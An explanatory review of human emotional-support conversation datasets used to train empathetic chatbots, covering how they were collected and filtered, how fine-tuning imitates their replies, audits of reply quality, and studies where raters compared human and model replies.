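# Are human emotional-support conversations good enough to train empathetic AI?

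## The datasets and how a model learns from them

When a person describes a feeling or a difficulty, an empathetic chatbot replies in a way meant to acknowledge the feeling and, in some designs, to ease it. Most of the recent ones start from a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. Researchers then train the model further on conversations in which one person, the seeker, describes distress and another, the supporter, tries to help. This young field has grown fast. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 studies published between 2020 and May 2024, including 9 from 2020 and 62 from 2023. Over that period researchers moved from specialised neural networks towards general-purpose language models like those behind ChatGPT.

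In much of this work, the model learns to reproduce the supporters' replies, and researchers often score the finished model by how closely its replies match those of the supporters. If many of the human replies are short, generic or badly matched to what the seeker feels, the model may learn the same faults and may get higher scores for them.

That worry combines three claims. The first is that many human replies are poor, which researchers can check by reading and rating them, without training a model. The second is that poor replies limit the model trained on them. Testing this takes an experiment that changes the replies and keeps the rest of the training the same. The third is that another method works better, such as cleaner data, conversations written by a language model, or training on rewards. Testing that requires comparing the methods on the same measure, ideally with people who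 want help.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A dataset could contain many poor replies and still produce a good model if training or output selection removes the faults. And even if poor replies do limit a model, every alternative could have worse faults.

### Empathy and emotional support

Most research on language technology treats empathy as the ability to understand another person's feelings and respond appropriately, according to Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, but 28 of the 48 papers they classified described empathy vaguely or not at all. Psychologists usually separate emotional empathy, an automatic reaction to what another person feels, from cognitive empathy, which means deliberately inferring what is in the other person's mind. People do this mainly by perspective-taking,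 or picturing the situation from the other person's point of view. A fuller working definition therefore has three parts: recognising a feeling, taking the other person's perspective, and responding appropriately.

None of this requires a view on whether a machine feels anything. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied how words may make someone feel understood, rather than empathy as a personal trait. Nearly all the studies in this field measure something similar, perceived empathy, which is how empathetic a reply seems to the person who receives or rates it. Expressed empathy, a related concept, is what trained readers look for in the text itself. In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) measured expressed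 empathy because asking distressed people to rate the replies they get is difficult and ethically risky. They acknowledged that perceived and expressed empathy can differ.

Emotional support is broader than empathy, which is one necessary part of it. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2021) defines it as reducing a person's distress and helping them understand and work through the challenge they face. The paper's scheme, adapted from a textbook model of helping skills, has three stages: exploring the problem, comforting the person, and helping them act. By the paper's test, a conversation works if the person's distress is less intense at the end than at the start.

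The difference affects how a reply scores. Suppose a seeker writes that an anxiety attack is coming on. Sharma and colleagues look for three things in the reply: warmth or concern, a stated understanding of the feeling ("This must be terrifying"), and a question that explores it ("Are you feeling alone right now?"). They count a reply that only advises the seeker to talk to friends as showing no empathy. Liu and colleagues classify the same advice as one of seven named support strategies, and a useful one if it comes after some exploration. So human replies that lack empathy by the first measure may still give good support.

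### Who is speaking

The most widely used collections come from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) hired 810 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to create EmpatheticDialogues, which they describe in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*. Each worker picked an emotion word from a short list, wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way, and then chatted about it with another worker, who saw neither the word nor the description. The researchers did not train these listeners to offer support. The 32 emotions in the full set include pride, joy and gratitude, so many of the listeners were congratulating someone.

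Liu and colleagues built ESConv partly to fix that. They wrote a tutorial with a test, which 425 of 5,449 applicants passed, and asked each supporter to choose a strategy before writing a message. About three quarters of the conversations concerned a problem the seeker had at the time, so although the conversations were a paid task, much of the distress was real. They aimed for the kind of help a friend or relative might give, and the strategies leave out techniques that need professional experience.

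Forum users are unpaid and write to each other about their own lives. Sharma and colleagues used data from TalkLife, a large peer-support network, and from 55 mental health communities on Reddit. They describe the supporters as well-meaning but untrained. Each example in this data is a post and one reply, so supporters have little chance to explore a problem before responding to it.

In another group of collections, the supporters have counselling training, but the seekers are playing a role and are not actually in distress. The Japanese collection KokoroChat, described in *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026), consists of hour-long text sessions in which professional counsellors and trainees play both parts. For the German e-mail counselling collection *GEMCo* (2026), Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues had two experienced counsellors write 50 exchanges between them, and collected 36 more from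 counsellors who corresponded for weeks with students playing clients.

Transcripts of therapy sessions come closest to professional practice, though many that look real are performances. AnnoMI contains motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a client's own reasons for changing a habit such as smoking. *PhilHumans* (2024), which presents the dataset, traces it to professionally produced demonstration videos, and *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) adds that the people in them are actors. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026), however, lists the speakers as clinicians and real clients. Newer video collections mix real and performed sessions. The collection in *MOCC-R1* (2026) has 3,709 dialogues led by counsellors with verified credentials, some with real clients and some with counsellors, students or conference participants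 playing the client.

Transcripts with real clients do exist. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) uses 1,610 sessions from Alexander Street, a publisher that supplies counselling material to academics, but all of them come from 37 clients. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese collection PsyDial keeps what real counsellors wrote and replaces the clients' side with text from a language model. *CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) gives comparable counts for several of the longer collections.

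| Collection | Who speaks | Size | Average length | Access | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues (English) | Crowdworkers | 24,850 conversations | 4.3 messages | Public | Rashkin and colleagues |
| ESConv (English) | Crowdworkers; supporters briefly trained | 1,053 conversations in the paper, 1,300 as released | About 30 messages | Public | Liu and colleagues; Gong and colleagues |
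| TalkLife | Forum users | 6.4 million threads, 18 million post–reply pairs | One post, one reply | By licence | Sharma and colleagues |
| Reddit mental health communities | Forum users | 1.6 million threads, 8 million post–reply pairs | One post, one reply | Public | Sharma and colleagues |
| KokoroChat (Japanese) | Counsellors and trainees in both roles | 6,589 sessions | 91 messages | Public | Qi and Inaba |
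| GEMCo (German) | Counsellors with invented or role-played clients | 86 e-mail exchanges | 8.5 e-mails | Public | Steigerwald and colleagues |
| AnnoMI (English) | Performers in demonstration videos | 133 sessions | 73 speaking turns | Public | Qi and Inaba |
| PsyDial (Chinese) | Real counsellors; clients rewritten by a model | 2,382 sessions | 76 messages | Public | Qi and Inaba |
| Alexander Street | Real therapists and clients | 1,610 sessions in one study | One therapy session | Offered to academics | *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics* |

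ESConv is reported in two sizes because its makers released more conversations than their paper describes. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) also counts 1,300 conversations, with 18,376 supporter messages, and later studies generally use that version.

### Why real counselling stays closed

The easily obtained collections in the table come mostly from amateurs or people playing a part. Real sessions between a professional and a client in need, which researchers would generally prefer, are the hardest to obtain because of privacy. A counselling transcript can name an illness, an affair or a suicide attempt that the client disclosed in confidence. Removing names helps, but the story itself may identify the person. US health-privacy law adds formal rules to the ethical duty of confidentiality.

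Researchers have found several ways around the problem, but each has a drawback. AnnoMI uses demonstration videos with their owners' consent. Role-play involves no real clients who need protecting, but Qi and Inaba note that it is expensive, which limits its scale. TalkLife licenses its data, and Crisis Text Line, a US text-message service, restricts access to its more than 80,000 conversations. A growing number of groups have a language model write the whole conversation.

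Steigerwald and colleagues made a rare comparison between substitute conversations and real ones. They had 86 substitute exchanges they could release and 124 real ones that clients had donated with consent, which they could describe only in aggregate. The counsellors' word choice in the substitutes was about as close to the real data as one half of the real data was to the other. The clients differed more. Real clients averaged 345 words per message, against 214 in the cases the counsellors invented and 139 in the role-plays. Nearly a quarter of the real exchanges ended after at most two messages, usually an enquiry and one reply, while every released exchange runs to its end. These figures come from e-mail counselling at one institution, so they may not apply to chat. Still, public collections in general probably underrepresent people who get one reply and never write back, for whom a poor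 reply would matter most.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The standard way to learn from these collections is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model further to reproduce example replies. Each supporter message in a conversation becomes a target, y, and everything before it becomes the input, x. The model assigns a probability to the first word of y given x, then to the second word given x and the first word, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole reply, p(y | x).

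The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gives the three words of a short reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole reply has probability 0.01 and a loss of about 4.6. A reply with probability 0.5 would cost only 0.7. Over N examples the average loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

After each batch of examples, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, L. Rashkin and colleagues trained on 19,533 conversations this way and kept the version with the lowest loss on another 2,770. Liu and colleagues used the same objective for ESConv.

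To see what this rewards, write d(y | x) for the share of people who would answer conversation x with reply y. With enough data, the average loss for that conversation splits into two parts:

L = H(d) + KL(d ‖ p)

H(d) is the entropy of the human replies, which measures how varied they are and does not depend on the model. KL(d ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. It is never negative and is zero only when p and d are the same. So the loss reaches its minimum when the model reproduces the distribution of replies in the data, a result that *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also derives.

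A toy case makes this concrete. Ten people answer the same message, three dismissively and seven kindly. Let q be the total probability that the model gives to dismissive replies, and ignore differences of wording within each kind. The average loss is

L(q) = −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 0.3, so a model that perfectly imitates these ten people is dismissive about three times in ten. Its loss is 0.61. A kinder model that is dismissive only 10% of the time has a loss of 0.76, and one that is dismissive 1% of the time has a loss of 1.39, so training pushes both back towards 30%.

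The formula does not account for whether a reply helps anyone. In AnnoMI, for example, 110 of the 133 sessions illustrate good counselling and the other 23 illustrate poor counselling. A model trained on all of them without the labels would learn to imitate both.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this point. If many people supply the examples, the best imitator reproduces the average of their habits, and a model that draws its outputs from that average can never score higher than the best person in the pool. In the toy case, where a kind reply scores 1 and a dismissive one scores 0, the imitator averages 0.7, the same as the ten people.

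There is some evidence that real models copy the proportions of strategies in their training data. Liu and colleagues examined 300 conversations between people and a model fine-tuned on ESConv, and found that the model's mix of questions, reassurance, suggestions and other strategies closely followed the human supporters' mix at each stage of the conversation. This comparison doesn't measure how well the model used those strategies.

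### Why real models can depart from their examples

The 30% figure assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution. Real datasets rarely contain ten replies to one message. EmpatheticDialogues has a single human reply at each point in a conversation, so the model has to combine what it learns from similar situations. How it does this depends heavily on its earlier training.

Most of that comes from pretraining, the earlier and much larger round of training on general text. Rashkin and colleagues pretrained their models on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations, compared with 19,533 conversations for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's habits without erasing what it learned in pretraining. The habits that remain can be worse than those in the support data, since internet conversation is often callous. They can also be better, because current general-purpose models have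 often had extensive further training in giving helpful answers before they are trained on support dialogues.

A model's replies also depend on the prompt, because the model learns the probability of each reply given an input. Liu and colleagues put a marker naming the strategy before each reply in their training data. The trained model could then choose a strategy itself or follow one the researchers supplied. If the dismissive replies in the toy case had their own marker, an operator could ask for the other kind, and the 30% would mostly disappear. A plain-language instruction can have a similar effect on a model that has learned to follow instructions.

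Decoding turns a model's probabilities into a reply. Few systems draw replies strictly in proportion to those probabilities. Many lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. Rashkin and colleagues used a form of beam search, which keeps several high-probability continuations and discards the rest. Zhang and colleagues showed that a low temperature acts like a majority vote among the people in the data, and can produce results better than any of them achieved individually. They trained one model on chess games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature near zero, both models played at about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect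 skill denoising and describe two others, skill selection and skill generalisation, which they studied with simulated experts.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to comforting people. The vote helps when mistakes are scattered and good answers coincide, as they often do in chess. With sympathetic replies, the good ones may be scattered and the bad ones may coincide, because a good reply picks up the details of the seeker's story and a generic one would fit any story. Suppose the three dismissive replies in the toy case are identical, while the seven kind ones all differ. Each kind reply then has probability 0.1 and the dismissive one 0.3. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole replies squares these numbers and rescales them, which raises the dismissive share from 30% to 56%. At a temperature near zero, the model would be dismissive every time.

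## What close reading of the datasets finds

In an audit, researchers examine the conversations without training a model on them. They count words, label what each reply does, or check how a dataset's creators recruited writers and chose which conversations to keep. Audits have found many short replies and many that express little empathy. In two advice forums, most replies played down the problem. The findings are hard to combine, mostly because the auditors disagree about what makes a good reply.

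### Short replies in EmpatheticDialogues

*A Critical Analysis of EmpatheticDialogues as a Corpus for Empathetic Engagement* (Debnath and Conlan, 2023) compares the dataset with two collections of small talk, DailyDialog and Persona-Chat. Conversations in EmpatheticDialogues average 4.3 messages, against 7.9 in DailyDialog and 7.4 in Persona-Chat. The speaker, who tells the story, averages 18.8 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) per message, while the listener averages 11.6. In DailyDialog the two sides write almost equal amounts, and in Persona-Chat the person who replies writes slightly more.

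A chatbot trained on this data usually learns the listener's part. A typical listener sends two messages, so each example of listening is only about 25 tokens long. That leaves little room to ask a question and respond to the answer. Some imbalance between speaker and listener is natural, since only the speaker has a story to tell, and its size depends on how one counts. Debnath and Conlan describe the speaker as twice as involved as the listener, but their table gives 1.69 speaker sentences for each listener sentence.

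The listeners' replies also show signs of being formulaic. Rashkin and colleagues listed the three content words that listeners used most for each of the 32 emotions. "That's" is among them for 26 emotions, and the three words for both "sad" and "devastated" are "sorry", "oh" and "hear". These common words suggest a narrow range of openings, though they don't prove that the replies are generic, because "that's" can begin a very specific sentence.

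A small group of people probably wrote much of this dataset. Workers took part in 61 conversations on average, but the median was only 8, so a few must have taken part in very many. Rashkin and colleagues limited the most active workers to 100 conversations, but only after collecting about 10,000 conversations. Individual habits are visible in the text. *Towards Persona-Based Empathetic Conversational Models* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that for 28 of the 32 emotions, replies by two different people shared less vocabulary than two random sets of replies.

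Debnath and Conlan also object that the emotion label sometimes appears in the conversation. A listener who reads "I am so scared" does not have to infer that the speaker is afraid. Of 19,306 opening descriptions in the training data, 1,015 (5%) contain the exact label, and the share rises to 11% if near-synonyms are included.

Debnath and Conlan write that both workers received the situation but not the label, whereas in the original paper's procedure the listener saw neither. So a leak could affect only the listener, and only if the speaker typed the label in the chat. Debnath and Conlan counted labels in the written descriptions, but in the examples that Rashkin and colleagues print, speakers open the chat with nearly the same words, so 5% is probably a fair estimate for the chats too. The fault is minor in any case, because people outside experiments also name their feelings.

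### Did anyone check for empathy?

The more serious criticism, that no step in the collection confirmed that the replies were empathetic, is mostly right. Rashkin and colleagues told the workers to be empathetic and read random samples of the most active workers' conversations, but do not say what they looked for. Crowdworkers later gave a sample of the human replies an average of 4.19 out of 5 for showing understanding of the speaker's feelings. Rashkin and colleagues used that rating as a benchmark for the models, not to remove weak replies.

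Debnath and Conlan argue that no method exists for validating empathy in a conversation, because empathy lies in how someone responds to changing cues and not in the text alone. From this they derive the "incidental empathy hypothesis", that ordinary small talk is just as empathetic as a dataset built to capture empathy. They did not test it. Their claim that no validation method exists seems too strong, since Sharma and colleagues had already trained readers to label expressed empathy with reasonable consistency. A practical problem with the hypothesis is that DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday conversations, contains few occasions for comforting anyone. Rashkin and colleagues point out that only about 5% of its messages carry an emotion label other than "none" or "happy".

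Welivita and Pu (2020) seem to contradict this criticism in *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, where they wrote that almost all the dialogues in EmpatheticDialogues are empathetic. They did not measure this, but gave it as a reason for choosing the dataset. They also cited the instructions given to the workers and the rarity of toxic replies, since they considered such replies a problem in Twitter data.

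Welivita and Pu took 20 conversations for each of eight basic emotions, and an expert labelled the intent of each of the 521 listener sentences. The labels reduced to 15 categories. Questioning made up 24% of the sentences, acknowledging 22%, agreeing 10%, consoling 8%, expressing sympathy 5%, suggesting 4% and disapproving about 1%. Welivita and Pu then trained a classifier to label the rest of the dataset, with 66% accuracy across 41 emotion and intent labels, and found that questions and acknowledgements were the most common responses regardless of the speaker's emotion.

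These proportions suggest that listeners were paying attention and were seldom hostile, but they cannot show that the replies were good. The researchers derived the categories from the same sentences and called them empathetic intents from the start, so every sentence, even a disapproving one, fell into one of them. A perceptive question and a lazy one get the same label. Only one person labelled the sentences, so there is no way to know whether someone else would have agreed.

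Both descriptions can therefore be true. Almost all of these dialogues probably count as empathetic if that only requires a stranger to respond kindly and on topic. Debnath and Conlan want the listener to recognise a feeling, place it in context and follow it as it changes, which is difficult in two short messages. They still conclude that the dataset contains some empathetic exchanges, each limited to one past event and one unchanging emotion.

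### How ESConv's makers selected conversations

The makers of ESConv screened their data much more heavily, in four steps.

The first was the training that only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. It had eleven short exercises, one for each of the three stages of support and one for each of the eight strategy labels (seven named strategies and "others"). Each exercise paired a conversation excerpt with a quiz question.

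The trained supporters and their seekers then produced 2,472 conversations. Liu and colleagues discarded those that the seeker had not finished and those with fewer than 16 messages, leaving 1,342.

Next came an automatic approval test based on message length and on surveys that the participants completed after chatting. A supporter had to meet at least three of these four conditions:

- The seeker rated the supporter's understanding of their feelings at 3 or more out of 5.
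- The seeker rated the relevance of the messages at 4 or more out of 5.
- The supporter's messages averaged at least 8 words.
- The seeker's distress, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by at least one point.

The seeker's messages also had to average at least 6 words. If the seeker had skipped the final survey, the last two ratings they gave during the chat had to be above 4 out of 5. Of the 2,472 conversations, 1,053 (43%) passed. A footnote gives the rule as two conditions out of three, but the detailed appendix and the description of the corrections both fit three out of four.

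Finally, Liu and colleagues corrected the data. In 130 conversations, the seeker's distress had not fallen but the other three conditions held. The researchers concluded that most of these seekers had misread the scale and rated how good they felt instead of how bad. They used the seekers' comments and the ratings they gave during the chat to revise the scores in 92% of these cases, and kept the conversations. They also had newly trained supporters review about 17% of the strategy labels, and changed 139 labels.

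To set the thresholds, the researchers asked three trained people to judge whether each of 100 conversations gave effective support, then looked for rules that reproduced those judgements. The chosen rule agreed with the judges at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.576, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A stricter rule scored 0.590 but would have removed more conversations. Lowering the minimum rating for understanding from 3 to 2 did not change the average agreement, which suggests that this condition had little effect on which conversations passed.

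### What the selection does to the evidence

The filter agrees moderately well with careful readers, so it probably raised the average quality of the conversations that remain, but it also limits what the finished dataset can show. Seekers' distress averaged 4.04 before the conversations and 2.14 after, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the support worked. However, the filter favoured conversations in which distress fell. Even if the supporters had had no effect, some seekers would still have felt better after twenty minutes, and a filter that favoured them would have produced a dataset in which distress fell. The study also had no comparison group of seekers who chatted about something else. The supporters may well have helped, but these figures can't show how much.

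The same caution applies to the ratings that seekers gave during the chats. Of 6,213 ratings, 80% are "good" or "excellent" and only 4% are "bad" or "very bad". But the seekers most likely to be unhappy were those who left early, and the first filter had removed every conversation they abandoned. It removed seekers who gave up on a clumsy supporter along with those whose internet connection failed, so a model trained on ESConv gets few examples of support going wrong and being repaired.

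The minimum length has a similar effect. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) reports that the 1,300 conversations in the version later researchers use have 16 to 120 messages, with a median of 27, so none shows a person being helped in ten messages. The rules account for much of the difference in length that researchers often note between these conversations and the shorter ones in EmpatheticDialogues. Rashkin and colleagues allowed at most 8 messages in EmpatheticDialogues, and Liu and colleagues required at least 16.

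The remaining conversations are still peer support. Questions make up 21% of the supporters' messages, reassurance 16% and suggestions 16%, while reflecting feelings accounts for 8% and restating what the seeker wrote for 6%. In another 9%, supporters describe similar experiences of their own. Gong and colleagues note that this self-disclosure is common between peers but that professional counselling norms discourage it. An auditor applying clinical standards would therefore count some of these messages as faults that an auditor looking for friendly support would accept.

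### How much empathy forum replies express

Sharma and colleagues measured expressed empathy in forum replies more directly, using EPITOME, a labelling scheme they developed from scales that psychologists use for face-to-face therapy. Readers rate three qualities of each reply as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2): warmth (*emotional reactions*), stated understanding (*interpretations*) and questions that explore the feeling (*explorations*). The total ranges from 0 to 6.

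"Everything will be fine" is a weak emotional reaction because it only hints at a feeling, while "I feel really sad for you" is a strong one. "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation, while naming the feeling or describing a similar experience is a strong one. "What happened?" is a weak exploration because it would fit any post, while a question about a particular feeling is a strong one. A reply containing only advice, information or abuse scores zero.

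Eight crowdworkers labelled 10,143 replies after each received up to an hour of phone training and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.69, higher than earlier studies had reported for empathy in face-to-face therapy.

| Mechanism | Platform | Absent | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | TalkLife | 51.8% | 41.7% | 6.5% |
| Emotional reactions | Reddit | 66.0% | 29.2% | 4.8% |
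| Interpretations | TalkLife | 78.3% | 2.5% | 19.1% |
| Interpretations | Reddit | 53.4% | 3.7% | 42.9% |
| Explorations | TalkLife | 72.7% | 10.9% | 16.4% |
| Explorations | Reddit | 84.4% | 3.4% | 12.2% |

The average total is about 1.4 out of 6 on TalkLife and 1.6 on Reddit. Sharma and colleagues also trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to 235,000 TalkLife exchanges about mental health, where the average was 1.09. These scores are low, but 6 is not a sensible target for a single reply. A short message that does nothing but name the seeker's feeling precisely scores 2, and it may be just what the person needed.

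Some evidence suggests that seekers value what the scheme measures. They were 79% more likely to start following a supporter after a reply that scored at least 1 than after one that scored 0. Replies with strong explorations got 44% fewer likes but 47% more answers, as expected, since explorations are questions. These are correlations, and friendlier supporters may differ in other ways.

Supporters did not improve with practice. Among people who joined TalkLife in 2015, emotional reactions fell by 36% over three years and the other two mechanisms barely changed, so choosing replies by experienced users would not be an easy way to get better training data. Feedback may work better. Three volunteers who rewrote replies with guidance from the classifier raised their average score from 0.8 to 3.0, but the test was very small, and the guidance showed them what raises the score.

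The classifier also seems to make little use of the seeker's post, which affects any audit based on it. When Sharma and colleagues gave it only the reply, its accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points, although it became worse at separating some of the rarer levels. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a later study that found that models doing this task tend to ignore the seeker's message. An automatic score probably reflects whether a reply contains a sympathetic sentence more than whether that sentence suits the seeker.

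### Empathetic replies on Reddit

Zhong and colleagues collected 355,000 conversations from two other Reddit forums: *happy*, where people post good news, and *offmychest*, where they post things they cannot tell anyone they know. Three annotators read 100 conversations from each, mixed with 100 from a forum for casual chat, and marked each conversation as empathetic or not. By majority vote, they judged 73% of the conversations from *happy* to be empathetic, compared with 61% of those from *offmychest* and 25% of the casual ones.

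Results from the casual forum, a rough test of the incidental empathy hypothesis, count against it. People seem to express more empathy where others come to share something emotional. With only 100 conversations per forum, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap between forums.

The 61% figure covers only short exchanges, because Zhong and colleagues kept only posts of up to 90 words and comments of up to 30. In *offmychest*, 24% of posts and 59% of comments are that short. The figure therefore leaves out longer posts, where a good answer is presumably harder to write. Zhong and colleagues also defined empathy fairly broadly, requiring only an appropriate emotional response, so congratulating someone on 43 years of marriage would count.

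Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CoMAE*, later ran classifiers trained on the EPITOME labels over the same corpus. In about 40% of the conversations they checked, the last reply showed none of the three mechanisms, even weakly, and they removed those conversations. The human judgements, weighted by forum size, put the share of conversations that were not empathetic at about 32%. The two estimates are fairly close, given that the human judges applied a looser definition than the classifiers did. By either method, roughly a third or more of these replies give a model little empathy to imitate.

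### Positivity in the wrong place

A warm reply can still be unhelpful. In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel (2025) studied replies that try to be encouraging but do not fit the seriousness of the problem, and distinguished three faults. A dismissive reply treats the person as overreacting ("Stop overthinking"). A minimising reply plays the problem down with generic or oversimplified advice, such as drinking more water and walking daily. An unrealistic reply promises that everything will work out if the person believes in themselves. A reply can have more than one of these faults.

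Two trained annotators labelled one human reply to each of 745 forum posts. The 366 posts from two advice forums were classed as mild concerns, and the 379 from forums about stress and grief as severe. The annotators marked 56.8% of the replies to mild concerns as minimising, compared with 26.8% of the replies to severe ones. They marked another 7% of the replies to severe concerns as dismissive.

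The first figure is high partly because of how minimising is defined. People go to an advice forum for advice, and most answers there are short. If generic advice counts as minimising, many ordinary answers will be labelled that way, including some that the asker welcomed. The annotators applied the definition consistently, though, with a kappa of 0.90 for human replies to mild concerns.

For severe concerns the kappa was only 0.34, meaning that trained readers often disagreed about which replies to grieving people were at fault, so the 26.8% is much less certain. Almajed and ALdayel plausibly attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of judging tone when someone is in great distress. On the stress and grief forums, they took the highest-ranked human reply to each post, so an average reply there may be worse. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of human replies with none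 of the three faults, so no conclusion should rest on them.

### From a faulty reply to a faulty model

The same reply can score well under one study's criteria and badly under another's. "Everything will be fine" counts as a weak emotional reaction under EPITOME, which raises a reply's score. Said to someone in mourning, it is close to what Almajed and ALdayel call unrealistic. On TalkLife, 42% of the labelled replies contain a weak emotional reaction, and the labels do not distinguish replies that comforted the seeker from those that dismissed them. A supporter who mentions their own anxiety attacks earns EPITOME's top score for interpretation but breaks a norm of professional counselling. Combining these studies into one percentage of bad human replies would therefore be a mistake.

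Even an undisputed fault in a dataset may have little effect on a model, depending on how researchers use the data. In EmpatheticDialogues, for example, the listener's messages are short. Rashkin and colleagues trained their models to produce only these messages, but Debnath and Conlan point out that other developers often remove the participant labels and train on the whole conversation as continuous text, so their models also learn from the speaker's longer messages. Both kinds of model use the same dataset, so researchers cannot tell from its word counts which will write the better reply. Almajed and ALdayel had to fine-tune models to see how training data affects misplaced positivity, and found that fine-tuning changed the mix of faults without eliminating them.

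## How human replies compare with model replies when people rate them

Even if human replies score low in an audit, models' replies may be no better. To compare them, researchers collect a human reply and a model's reply to the same message and ask people to rate both without revealing who wrote which. Raters nearly always prefer the models' replies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent reviews of such work. In one, all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, and in the other, 13 of 15 studies did. It is less clear what causes the gap and whether it makes human conversations unsuitable as training data.

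### Ratings of EmpatheticDialogues replies

Most comparisons use human replies written for the study. *Are Large Language Models More Empathetic than Humans?* (Welivita and Pu, 2024) instead used replies from a training set, EmpatheticDialogues. The study sampled 2,000 conversations, spread about evenly over the dataset's 32 emotions, and kept the speaker's opening message and the listener's first reply. Four models then answered the same openings. A separate group of 200 people rated the replies from each source, human or model. Each person rated ten replies as bad, okay or good, so each reply received one rating.

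| Source of replies | Bad | Okay | Good | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 17% | 34% | 49% | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 28% | 65% | 35 |
| LLaMA-2 (70B) | 9% | 30% | 61% | 53 |
| Mixtral | 10% | 30% | 60% | 61 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 12% | 34% | 54% | 54 |

GPT-4 received 31% more good ratings than the human listeners, a difference of 15 percentage points. The human listeners received more than twice as many bad ratings as GPT-4.

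GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller when the speaker expressed a negative emotion, as in most messages a support chatbot has to answer. Raters marked 60% of GPT-4's replies to negative emotions as good, compared with 48% of the human replies. For positive emotions, which speakers expressed in 44% of the openings, the figures were 70% and 52%.

The models had an apparent advantage because their prompt defined cognitive, affective and compassionate empathy in the same words as the raters' tutorial, whereas the original crowdworkers had only been told to be empathetic. An earlier version of the dataset suggests that this made little difference. *Scoring with Large Language Models* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes that version as having three replies to each opening: one from a person, one from ChatGPT with a plain prompt, and one from ChatGPT with the prompt that defines empathy.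 Raters marked 3,549 of those 6,000 replies as good. If Welivita and Pu reused the ratings of the human and GPT-4 replies in their later study, as their account implies, subtracting the good ratings for those replies from 3,549 leaves 1,268 for the plain prompt, or 63%, which is almost the same as with the definitions.

### The dropped tacos

*Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which later used these rated replies as training data, prints one example in full. The bottom fell out of a speaker's Taco Bell bag, and the speaker complained that "my wonderful taco's covered the ground". The human listener replied "NOT THE TACOS!!!!", then said they could understand how frustrating that was, especially when you have a taste for something and it's suddenly gone. This reply scored 1 (bad). GPT-4's reply began "I'm really sorry to hear about your tacos",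 said it's frustrating when something doesn't go as planned, and said it could understand why the speaker was upset. That reply scored 3 (good).

The two replies have much the same content. Both name the frustration and express understanding, so under EPITOME both should get credit for interpreting the speaker's feelings. They differ mainly in tone. The listener treated the accident as a mock tragedy, which arguably suits someone who calls a taco wonderful, while GPT-4 treated it as a real misfortune. Many people would prefer the listener's reply from a friend. Mixtral's reply also scored 3, although it claimed to have "been there too" and offered to help get a new taco.

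Welivita and Pu give a similar example, in which a speaker's grandmother still sends food. The human listener replied that his mother does the same even though he is a grown man, and the rater marked the reply as bad. Welivita and Pu point out that he talked about himself instead of the speaker's emotion. This criticism is reasonable, but people often show empathy by sharing similar stories.

An unknown number of the 342 bad ratings therefore probably reflect a casual or joking style more than a lack of empathy, especially since the raters had just read a tutorial defining empathy in earnest terms. The taco score could also reflect one rater's taste, since a different person rated each of the two replies. The percentages in the table average over 200 raters per source, so they are much more dependable than any single score.

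### Human writers who were trying to be empathetic

A fairer test than short chats between crowdworkers would use people trying hard to comfort someone. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) asked a research assistant trained in psychology to answer 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work, writing whatever would best help the person feel better in 100 to 150 words. The 193 raters saw every reply to a post, unlabelled and in random order, and scored each for empathy from 1 to 5.

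The assistant's replies averaged 3.41, compared with 4.09 for both GPT-4 and Llama 2 and 3.70 for Mistral. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to show very little empathy, its average fell to 2.21, so the raters were paying attention to the text. Asking for a great deal of empathy raised GPT-4's average only to 4.14, a difference that could be due to chance. A second study, with 120 posts and no human replies, produced similar scores for the three models.

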